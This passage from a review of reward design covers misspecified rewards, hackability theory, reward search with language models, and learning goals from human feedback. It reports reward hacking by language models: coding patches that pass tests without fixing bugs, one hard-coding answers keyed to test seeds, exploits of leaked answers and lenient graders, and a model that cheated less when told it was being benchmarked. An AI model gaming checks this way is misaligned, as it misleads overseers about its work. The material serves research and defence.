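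| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Health cost penalised too little | Weights | No |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
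| Riverraid | Movement penalised too little | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

In one clear example, an agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway where traffic joined from a slip road. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed, which sounds equivalent. Agents with small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. Motorway traffic no longer had to make room, so average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

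An invented example shows why one measure can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose ten cars can all travel at 25 metres per second if everyone merges. If one car stops and the other nine speed up to 30, the average speed rises to 27. The stopped car can't pull the average speed down by more than the tenth it would have contributed, but its travel time grows without limit while it waits.

In four of the five cases where true reward fell, it fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size, so a designer who tested only smaller networks would have had little warning.

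The count of five depends on some choices by the researchers. In the insulin case, agents with larger networks protected the patient's health better but at greater expense, which is a failure only if the patient cares most about cost. On the other hand, the underweighted movement penalty in Riverraid did no harm as networks grew, but it lowered the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer. The researchers also introduced all nine flaws deliberately, so the results can't show how often designers make such mistakes by accident.

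Optimising a flawed reward can lower the true reward even when the two have a strong positive correlation across an agent's runs, as they did in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked. The correlation describes how the agent already behaves, and optimisation may lead it to behave in ways that those runs don't include.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy of moderate skill. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one test, where guessing would score 50.

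### When is a flawed reward safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for flawed rewards that are safe however hard an agent optimises them. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the written reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

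J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the written return but lowers the true one. If no such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and raising the written return can never lower the true one. Unhackability is a looser version of the ranking test, applied to policies, because two policies can tie under one reward but not the other.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values each clean room at 1. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer to have those two rooms clean.

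A reward can also sometimes safely ignore differences in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a reward of 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. In the earlier example, the written reward ignores the kitchen, but every room is worth 1 to the owner. One robot cleans only the attic, every day. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. The written reward gives the first robot 1 per day and the second 0.9, so it ranks the first higher, although the second is worth 1.9 per day to the owner and the first only 1.

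Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This result assumes that all policies are available, including random ones.

The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits to each state and action. Expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these coordinates, so for each reward function it rises fastest in one direction. Unless two reward functions share the same direction, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and randomised policies make that step possible.

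It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the written reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy. The result changes if the agent must choose from a finite list, such as all deterministic policies. In that case, an unhackable reward that differs from the true one always exists, but the proof builds it from the true reward, which the designer usually doesn't have.

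A reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes therefore can't be guaranteed to stand in for everything else the agent's owner cares about. The theorem also covers rewards learned from people, and agents do over-optimise reward models. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

"Hackable" is a broad label, however. A reward can count as hackable because of two policies that differ trivially, or two that no learning algorithm would ever encounter. The reversal can even be harmless, as when a dishwashing robot solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice.

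*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to ordinary usage, based on a reference policy such as typical human driving. A written reward is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximises it earns a lower true return than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. The motorway example meets the 2024 definition because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but the agent that blocks the slip road does worse than human drivers.

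### Tests as rewards for language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a program can mark. In a typical coding task, the model receives a bug report and a copy of the software, edits the code, and earns a reward if the result passes a set of tests. Code can pass the tests without fixing the bug, so even this hand-written sparse reward, which should be hard to get wrong, may contain what Pan and colleagues would call the wrong concept.

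In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bugs with known fixes. Rajan asked a language model for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, ran them, and compared their behaviour with that of the known fix. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 22.4 per cent of the tasks had at least one wrong patch that passed. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8 per cent. The tests were the same both times, so a developer who checks them with a weak model will underestimate how much a stronger model can exploit them.

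Those figures come from models that Rajan had told to cheat. To see what happens without that instruction, Rajan examined data that other developers had used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests. Of the 873 patches, 19.4 per cent gave a different result from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, but a language model classified 6.9 per cent of the 873 patches as wrong. Including a second model's review gave a range of 6.4 to 10.5 per cent, and no person checked the labels. One wrong patch checked for the random seeds used in the test and looked up the answers in a table in its own code.

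*Maco-RL* (2026) describes a project that used reinforcement learning to train agents on a mixture of tasks. Some of the coding environments still contained the answer, for example in the software's version history, a compiled copy or a package cache. In one early run, the model exploited such leaks in 12.33 per cent of all trajectories on CodeWorld, a set of coding tasks, and in 42.84 per cent of those that earned a positive reward. Rewarding these exploits taught the model to find the answer rather than write it. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering.

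Other tasks have no tests, so a language model or a simple rule marks the answer instead. The Maco-RL team's model grader was too lenient about invalid tool calls, which contributed to repeated reward collapses on one set of tasks. The team added stricter checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt with a malformed call at zero reward. Training then stayed stable for the next 100 steps.

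In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reward for chart questions checked only the answer's format. Training raised the reward 4.7-fold but accuracy only 1.1-fold.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a model grader, such as favouring answers that praise themselves. On both datasets, the model being trained learned to exploit the self-praise bias. After a certain point, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased reward stalled or fell. No hacking appeared in two of the study's eight settings. The paper suggests this was because the model rarely produced the favoured behaviour by chance, so training had little to reinforce.

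The same mechanism can make hacking appear suddenly. Suppose a model tries a shortcut once in 10,000 attempts, and training doubles the odds every ten steps. After 70 steps, the shortcut appears in about 1 per cent of attempts, which is easy to miss. After 130 steps it appears in 45 per cent, and after 170 in 93 per cent. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict this rise before training begins. Its predictions identify the training tasks that contribute most to hacking, and choosing tasks on this basis delayed hacking in further training runs.

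### Guarding the grader

The obvious defence is to close the loopholes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several protections for coding tasks. The developers removed later version history from the software, so the model could not look up the fix. They tested each patch in a separate environment, where changes the model had made to its own workspace could not affect the tests. Another model then inspected every patch that passed and gave zero reward to those it classed as hacks.

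Better tests are hard to produce automatically. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block wrong patches, 61.9 per cent of the new tests also failed on the correct fix, so using those tests as rewards would have penalised correct fixes.

A monitor that can set the reward to zero becomes part of the reward function, so an agent can learn to exploit its mistakes. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising detected hacks can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. They instead direct the training updates from detected hacks into a separate set of parameters, which they delete afterwards. In their experiments, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tried it only with small models and simple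 monitors.

Training a model to have good values may not stop it from hacking its reward either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-20b such training, then rewarded it on coding tasks with loopholes. It tested the model on ImpossibleBench, where the tests are altered to contradict the instructions. A model can pass them only by cheating, so nobody has to judge its intentions. The earlier training did not prevent reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared closely related models on identical tasks and found substantially more hacking in those that had undergone reinforcement learning after their initial training.

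The newest models appear to cheat less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In tentative tests described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on a benchmark designed to tempt it to cheat, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

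A low cheating rate on such a benchmark may not carry over to ordinary work. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also exploited the flawed scoring method of an ordinary programming task that peralice had included as a control.

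## Can language models write the reward instead?

Language models can write reward functions for other agents. Most systems that do this automate the trial and error that Booth's participants did by hand. A language model writes candidate reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each one, and the model revises the code based on the results.

### The search loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the version that most later work extends, and tested it on simulated robots. The search begins with a description of the task and the simulator's source code, which shows the model what a reward can measure, such as the position of an object or the speed of a joint. It then repeats four steps:

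1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, usually weighted sums of several terms.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one that runs without errors.
3. The benchmark's own task metric, such as the success rate, scores every policy, and the search keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward with a log of how the metric and each term changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

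The log helps because the metric alone doesn't show what went wrong. If one term barely changes during training, for example, the agent is probably not learning from it, and the model can rescale or replace it. After five rounds, the search returns the best reward it has found.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records a run in which a model wrote eight reward functions, all from the same instructions, for pressing a button with a robot arm. All eight passed the automatic checks for coding errors, and only training showed which ones worked. After a million steps of training on each, the best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of test episodes and the worst in none. The search kept the best reward, and the model revised it using the values of its terms for reaching, pressing and centring.

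Ma and colleagues ran Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. On 24 of the tasks, its rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Those researchers had an advantage because they had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit their own rewards. But Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task and choose between them using the same metric that decided the comparison, while the researchers' rewards stayed fixed.

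On several tasks, Ma and colleagues also started the search from the researchers' reward, and the resulting reward beat both the original and the one Eureka wrote from scratch. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. The experts in Booth's study had the same trouble, even though they had to consider only hunger and thirst.

### Which parts of the search help?

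Researchers have since proposed many variations. *R²E* (2026) gives parallel copies of the model different roles so that their proposals vary more. The racing system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) writes ten rewards per round and trains agents only on the five that agree best with earlier preferences between trajectories. Teams tend to use their own models, tasks and training budgets, so their results are hard to compare.

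*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a common test, BIRD, and uses it to compare six published methods on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all six methods, and five of them trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards instead of only the current best, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another. The sixth method, CARD, used about a tenth as much training as the others and did worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest.

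The BIRD team then switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping each policy as it was when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end of training
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of the search

The four do not include feedback on each term of the reward, which Eureka's log provides. When Ma and colleagues removed the log, Eureka's average score fell by 28.6 per cent. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and from language models several years apart, but they show that such findings carry over poorly to a new setting.

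Extra rounds also brought diminishing returns, probably because later revisions mostly adjusted weights. On seven of the ten Meta-World tasks (table-top jobs for a robot arm), results were about the same whether the search generated 16 rewards in one round or split them across many smaller rounds. On three of the harder tasks, a single round did worst, so feedback helps when the first attempts leave room for improvement.

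The BIRD team tested how far simple changes could improve RDA, a method that uses a model's judgement of the robot's behaviour instead of the task metric. They tried 24 configurations on four tasks and chose one with five additions, which they called ERA-U. The model describes its plan before it writes the code, and the search keeps each policy's best checkpoint. The judge gives a continuous score and receives data on the simulator's state as well as images. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher. A second version, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks rewards using the benchmark's own measure.

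ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across the 21 tasks, in a rating system like the one used for chess players. The order stayed the same when the team left out the tasks they had used for development, so it is unlikely to be just a result of tuning the recipes to those tasks. But one of the older methods had the highest average on 7 of the 20 tasks where the methods' results differed.

### High scores for strange behaviour

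These rankings are based on the benchmark's scores. To check the scores against human judgement, two BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each policy. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. The table shows the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's scores.

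| Benchmark | Kind of task | Clips | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-World | Robot arm at a table | 79 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple moving bodies | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | Robot arm caring for a patient | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | Humanoid walking and crawling | 67 | 0.26 |

The low figures have different causes. In Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because the arm often looked well placed, and the video didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. In HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher than the benchmark, whose hand-written reward, called the reference reward, gives credit for posture and forward speed. Nine of the 67 walking and crawling policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies, one that hopped while facing backwards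 and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much of the reference reward as those nine.

One Assistax policy learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch and did well on the reference reward. But at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Two raters who helped write the paper are a weak sample of human opinion. They agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54). The 0.26 for HumanoidBench is also hard to interpret, since it covers only two tasks and the raters scored nearly every clip near the bottom of the scale, leaving little variation to correlate. The backwards hopping is better evidence, because anyone can see that it isn't walking. A stronger search would only find more ways to satisfy a reward like that.

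### Can another model judge the behaviour?

One way to catch such behaviour is to have a model look at it. *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the task metric with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into steps, uses frames from each policy's runs to score every step from 0 to 1, and explains the score.

In one of their tasks, a humanoid must walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. Eureka found a policy that threw the package to the target. An early RDA policy pushed the package there by leaning on it with the humanoid's torso. The judge gave this 0.5 for the step that required both hands, and the model rewrote the reward. The new version multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so a push without both hands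 received no reward.

Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka's scored 0.47, though RDA's succeeded slightly less often. However, GPT-4.1 gave those scores and GPT-5 had guided the search, so one OpenAI model was scoring behaviour that another had selected. The human raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that none of the methods, including RDA, consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on the humanoid and patient-care tasks.

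*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how well such judges recognise success. It tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms, taken from 14 sources, asking whether each attempt had succeeded. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77. The models did well when success depended on where an object had moved, but when it depended on physical contact, as in fitting parts together, none scored above 0.60. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model. Cropping the video to the relevant part raised the best score by only 2.3 points.

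None of the 13 models is among the strongest available in late 2026, but newer judges have had similar trouble. When the BIRD team used Claude Opus 5 as a judge, its ratings of high-scoring policies, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the benchmark's by an average of about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. On low-scoring policies, it did as well as the human raters. A search that relies on this judge therefore gets worse guidance as its policies improve.

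The type of error a judge makes also matters, because accepting unclear failures can lead the search to keep policies that only look successful, while missing successes mostly slows it down. Navasardyan and colleagues read Gemma 4's reasoning and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. GPT-5 erred the other way when *OSCAR* (2026) tested it on 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. It recognised 90 per cent of the failures but only 66 per cent of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.78.

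### Choosing weights without training a policy

All of these methods need a simulator in which the agent can fail thousands of times. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS) for tasks where trial runs are too slow or dangerous. EARS builds the reward without running the environment.

EARS starts with a conversation between two copies of Gemini 3, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. They list what people might care about, drop whatever they can't measure from the agent's observations, and write the rest as short Python functions, called features. For setting COVID restrictions, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the rules. The models also estimate each feature's lowest and highest possible totals over a full run.

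The second stage finds a weight for each feature from comparisons between imagined trajectories. An imagined trajectory is a list of feature totals drawn at random from the estimated ranges, so no policy has to produce it, and it may not be physically possible.

Suppose outcome A has 2,000 patient-days in critical care and 100 days of lockdown, while outcome B has 5,000 and 40. Someone who prefers A would accept 60 more days of lockdown to avoid 3,000 patient-days, so to them a day of lockdown is less bad than 50 patient-days. The next question might lower B's figure to 3,500 patient-days, which tests whether a day of lockdown is less bad than 25. EARS chooses its questions similarly. It draws many pairs that differ in at most two features and asks about the pair on which the weights that still fit the earlier answers disagree most.

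*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* had already used "what if?" questions to learn a reward. That method generates the hypothetical behaviour with a model of the environment trained on recorded data, while EARS does not use such a model.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations from Pan's study. In each simulation, they treated two different rewards in turn as the true one, and they graded the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. With 2,000 noisy answers simulated from the true reward, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic task and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin task. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers simulated the answers using a stand-in for the true reward, which they had fitted to the same 500 trajectories they later used for grading.

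A second test avoids this problem and is closer to how someone might use the method. A language model reads a description of the goal and answers the comparisons itself. The alternative is for a model to write the whole reward from the same description. The researchers tried an ordinary description, like one a careful person might write, and a very detailed one, which a model wrote after reading the true reward's code. The table shows the results for five of the six true rewards.

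| True reward | Written directly, ordinary description | Written directly, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic: health, light restrictions, stable rules | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: patient's health | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps, smooth driving | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

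The sixth adds a political cost to the pandemic task. EARS scored only 0.32 on it when given the detailed description, and writing the reward directly did worse.

Extra detail often didn't help a model that wrote the reward directly. Its score was lower with the detailed description in three of the five rows, although each figure averages only three runs and the differences are within the noise. The detailed text for the patient's health gave the rate at which to trade off insulin against a measure of glucose risk, but the model still had to work out how to calculate that risk from a blood reading. EARS scored 0.84 with the same text.

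Direct writing worked best when the reward involved few trade-offs, as with average speed. But comparisons did not always help. EARS did little better on the traffic reward with three goals, and with the ordinary description it did worse there than direct writing. EARS also depends on the features from the first stage. When the researchers used the simulator's raw observations instead, the two insulin scores from simulated answers fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07.

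No person answered any of the comparisons, so nobody knows whether people can judge outcomes that may be impossible, or would be willing to answer 1,000 or 2,000 questions. The researchers also didn't train policies on the finished rewards. The 500 test trajectories came from agents learning under the true reward, and an agent that optimises EARS's reward could behave in ways that don't appear in any of them.

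### Searching for a reward and writing one untested

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of experts on most tasks, but the rewards that Gemini 3 wrote directly for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues often ranked trajectories badly. The main difference is that Eureka could test its rewards. Its first attempts were worse than the experts' rewards on average, and it overtook them only after several rounds. If one reward in five works, a search that tests eight finds a working one 83 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single attempt. Without testing, there is no way to distinguish the reward that leads to pressing the button 89 per cent of the time from the one that leads to never touching it.

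The two groups also measured different things. Eureka and BIRD score the policy that a reward produces, while the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient scores how the reward ranks behaviour, and a search can improve one score without improving the other. The BIRD team measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward, after removing any potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, over five rounds and 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one case and rose in ten. The distance had almost no relation to the benchmark score. As in Hungry-Thirsty, a reward found this way can guide one learner well and still describe the goal badly or fail with another learner.

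Search is the better-tested choice when the simulator takes little compute to run and the metric is reliable. EARS suits tasks where every trial run takes a lot of resources. But search still needs a score to optimize, and EARS still needs a person's judgment or written description of which outcome is better.

Ma and colleagues acknowledged that a task metric may not match what people want, and in one experiment they used human comments instead. A person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and typed comments on its gait, and the model used them to revise the reward. Twenty people who had not worked on the project then compared this runner with one trained on the Eureka reward that scored best on the metric. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, which was a little slower but looked safer and more stable.

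## What can a person's behaviour tell an agent about the goal?

The typed comments that improved the humanoid's gait are a teaching signal, which is anything a person does that an agent treats as evidence about the goal. People also give such evidence without meaning to. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) mentions a row of shoes at a front door. Someone took the trouble to line them up, so a household robot can infer that it shouldn't scatter them.

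Imagine a robot that delivers coffee in an office. The people there could teach it in at least eight ways:

| Signal | What the person does | What it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | Gives one delivery a score, such as 7 out of 10 | Roughly how good that delivery was, on the person's own scale |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two deliveries | Which has the higher return, but not by how much |
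| Demonstration | Steers the robot through a delivery | That this route is better than the others the person could have taken |
| Correction | Pushes the robot onto a different path | That the new path is better than the robot's own |
| Description | Makes a general remark, such as "spills are worse than delays" | How some feature affects the reward wherever it occurs |
| Switching off | Stops the robot partway | That stopping there is better than what the robot was about to do |
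| State of a room | Uses the room before the robot arrives | What people took the trouble to do or avoid |
| Written reward | Writes a reward function and tests it in some setting | Which behaviour is good in that setting |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies feedback by how many runs the person judges at once, how much of a run each judgement covers, and whether it concerns the behaviour itself or a feature of it, such as speed. It also classifies feedback by whether the person watches, acts or shares control with the agent, whether the person gives it on purpose, and whether the aim is to evaluate, instruct or describe.

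Judging a whole run once takes a person little effort, but the agent then has to work out which steps led to the judgement. Judging every step avoids that problem but is tedious. Ratings require the person to keep to a steady scale. People find comparisons easier because the options serve as reference points for each other, but each comparison carries little information. Kaufmann and colleagues regard emergency stops as only a supplement to other signals, because stops are infrequent and mainly show what to avoid.

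### Treating every signal as a choice

To learn from such different signals, an agent needs a rule that turns each of them into evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues propose one rule for all of them, called reward-rational choice. It treats a signal as an option that the person picked, more or less reliably, because it leads to a high return under the true reward. The designer has to specify three things:

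- the choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done, including what they did
- a grounding function ψ, which maps each option c to a trajectory ψ(c), so that a reward function can score it
- a rationality coefficient β, which says how reliably the person picks the better option

If r(ψ(c)) is the return of that trajectory under the reward function r, the probability that the person picks option c* is

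P(c* | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option c in the choice set. This is the Boltzmann choice model. When β is 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, they pick the best option more and more reliably. At any value in between, they often confuse options that are nearly as good as each other and rarely choose one that is much worse.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential by supposing that a designer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of all the probability distributions consistent with that average, so it adds no further assumption about the person. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This makes the model a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way (see "Why do the guarantees fall short of practice?").

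Comparisons fit the formula directly. The choice set contains the two trajectories on offer, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and each stands for itself. The formula then simplifies to

P(ξ₁ over ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)]))

which is the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between the two returns matters.

Switching a robot off is also a choice between trajectories, though less obviously. If the person does nothing, the robot follows the trajectory it was already going to follow. If they press the off button, it follows the same trajectory up to that moment and then stays where it is. When someone switches off a robot that is rolling towards a staircase, the agent can infer that standing still has a higher return than going over the edge. It can use this the next time it comes near any stairs.

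Some signals need a more elaborate mapping to behaviour. When a person pushes a robot arm aside, the push changes the arm's position at only one moment, so Jeon and colleagues smoothly adjust the rest of the planned path to pass through the new point. An untrodden carpet next to a paved path corresponds to all the past behaviour that would have left it that way, from which a robot can infer that it should stay off the carpet too.

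### What else could the person have done?

The same behaviour can tell an agent more or less depending on the choice set, which is the set of options the person could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes to the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns that the person wants it to stay off the rug, but learns nothing about the goal, since both routes end there. If the person demonstrates the same route instead, the robot also learns that the goal matters, because the person could have gone anywhere in the room.

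An agent can also interpret an instruction by considering what else the person could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. A robot that reasons this way will carry on with its task and keep out of the water.

Nobody can observe the options a person had in mind, so the designer has to guess them, and a different guess can reverse what the agent infers. Suppose someone stops a robot after the sixth of ten planned steps. In Jeon and colleagues' model, this is evidence only that standing still is better than the last four steps. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the person sees the whole plan and chooses the best moment to stop it. The agent can then infer that steps four to six were worth taking, because the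 person could have stopped it after step three. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person becomes more likely to intervene as mistakes build up, so the stop is evidence against the steps before it, including steps four to six.

The decision to switch the robot off may itself be informative. If the person could have corrected the robot's path instead, switching it off suggests that no small correction would have been enough. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice and propose applying the same formula to it.

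### How far should one answer move the agent?

Once the designer has chosen a model, the agent can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the person's choice under that reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the coffee robot has made one slow, clean delivery and one fast delivery with a spill, and a person prefers the clean one. The agent is considering two reward functions. Reward A mainly gives points for speed, and reward B mainly penalises spills.

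| Candidate | Return of clean delivery | Return of spilled delivery | Chance of preferring clean, β = 1 | Chance of preferring clean, β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward A | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Reward B | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |

If the agent starts out equally confident in both, the probability of B after this answer is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77, when β is 1. When β is 5, it is about 0.99.

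The person gave the same answer in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how reliable the agent assumes they are. If their rationality is really 1, B is the true reward in only 77 per cent of such cases, but an agent that assumes their rationality is 5 will be 99 per cent sure that B is the true reward.

The agent cannot find β by collecting more answers of the same kind, because the formula contains β and the returns only as a product. Doubling every return and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues say that researchers have usually set β to 1 or some other fixed value for every kind of signal, and they propose estimating it separately for each kind. In their calibration procedure, a person pursues a goal the agent already knows, and the agent calculates which β best explains the person's choices.

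In a test in simulated grid worlds, the agent calibrated β on four known rewards, with five answers for each, and then inferred an unknown reward from another five answers. When the simulated person was very unreliable, the calibrated agent inferred much better rewards than an agent that assumed β was 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by g under the true reward, its probability under that reward is at most exp(−βg). In the coffee example, g is 1 if A is true and the person prefers the clean delivery. The limit is then 0.37 when β is 1 but only 0.007 when β is 5, so a single slip can nearly rule out the true reward. An agent that sets β too low stays uncertain for longer, but if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains one of the best explanations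 of their choices however low β is. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose a low β when they can't calibrate it.

They also ran a study in which seven people demonstrated routes using deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Calibration improved what the agent learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample was too small to settle much, and calibration requires people to pursue an assigned goal as they would their own.

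### A written reward is evidence too

Reward-rational choice treats a written reward as one more signal about the goal, whereas people usually treat it as the definition of the task. The choice set contains all the reward functions the designer could have written, and each stands for the behaviour it produces in the setting where the designer tested it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced this interpretation. They assume that a designer with true reward r* is more likely to write a reward r̃ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

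P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β · E[r*(ξ)])

Here ξ is a trajectory that the agent follows in the training environment when it pursues r̃, and E is the average over such trajectories. The agent uses r̃ to infer a probability for each candidate true reward. If two candidates would produce the same behaviour in training, the agent should assign them the same probability, even if the designer wrote down one of them.

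In Booth's study, P23's reward made the agent fetch food when the food was close to the water but not when it was far away. If P23 had tested the reward only with the food close to the water, an agent using this method would treat it as evidence about that layout alone. The plain task metric also produces the intended behaviour in that layout, so the agent should remain unsure what P23 wanted when the food was far away.

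Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map also had lava on 5 per cent of its cells, an unforeseen hazard that the written reward did not penalise. A robot that took the reward literally would drive straight across the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot could infer that the training map gave no evidence about lava, because any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour there.

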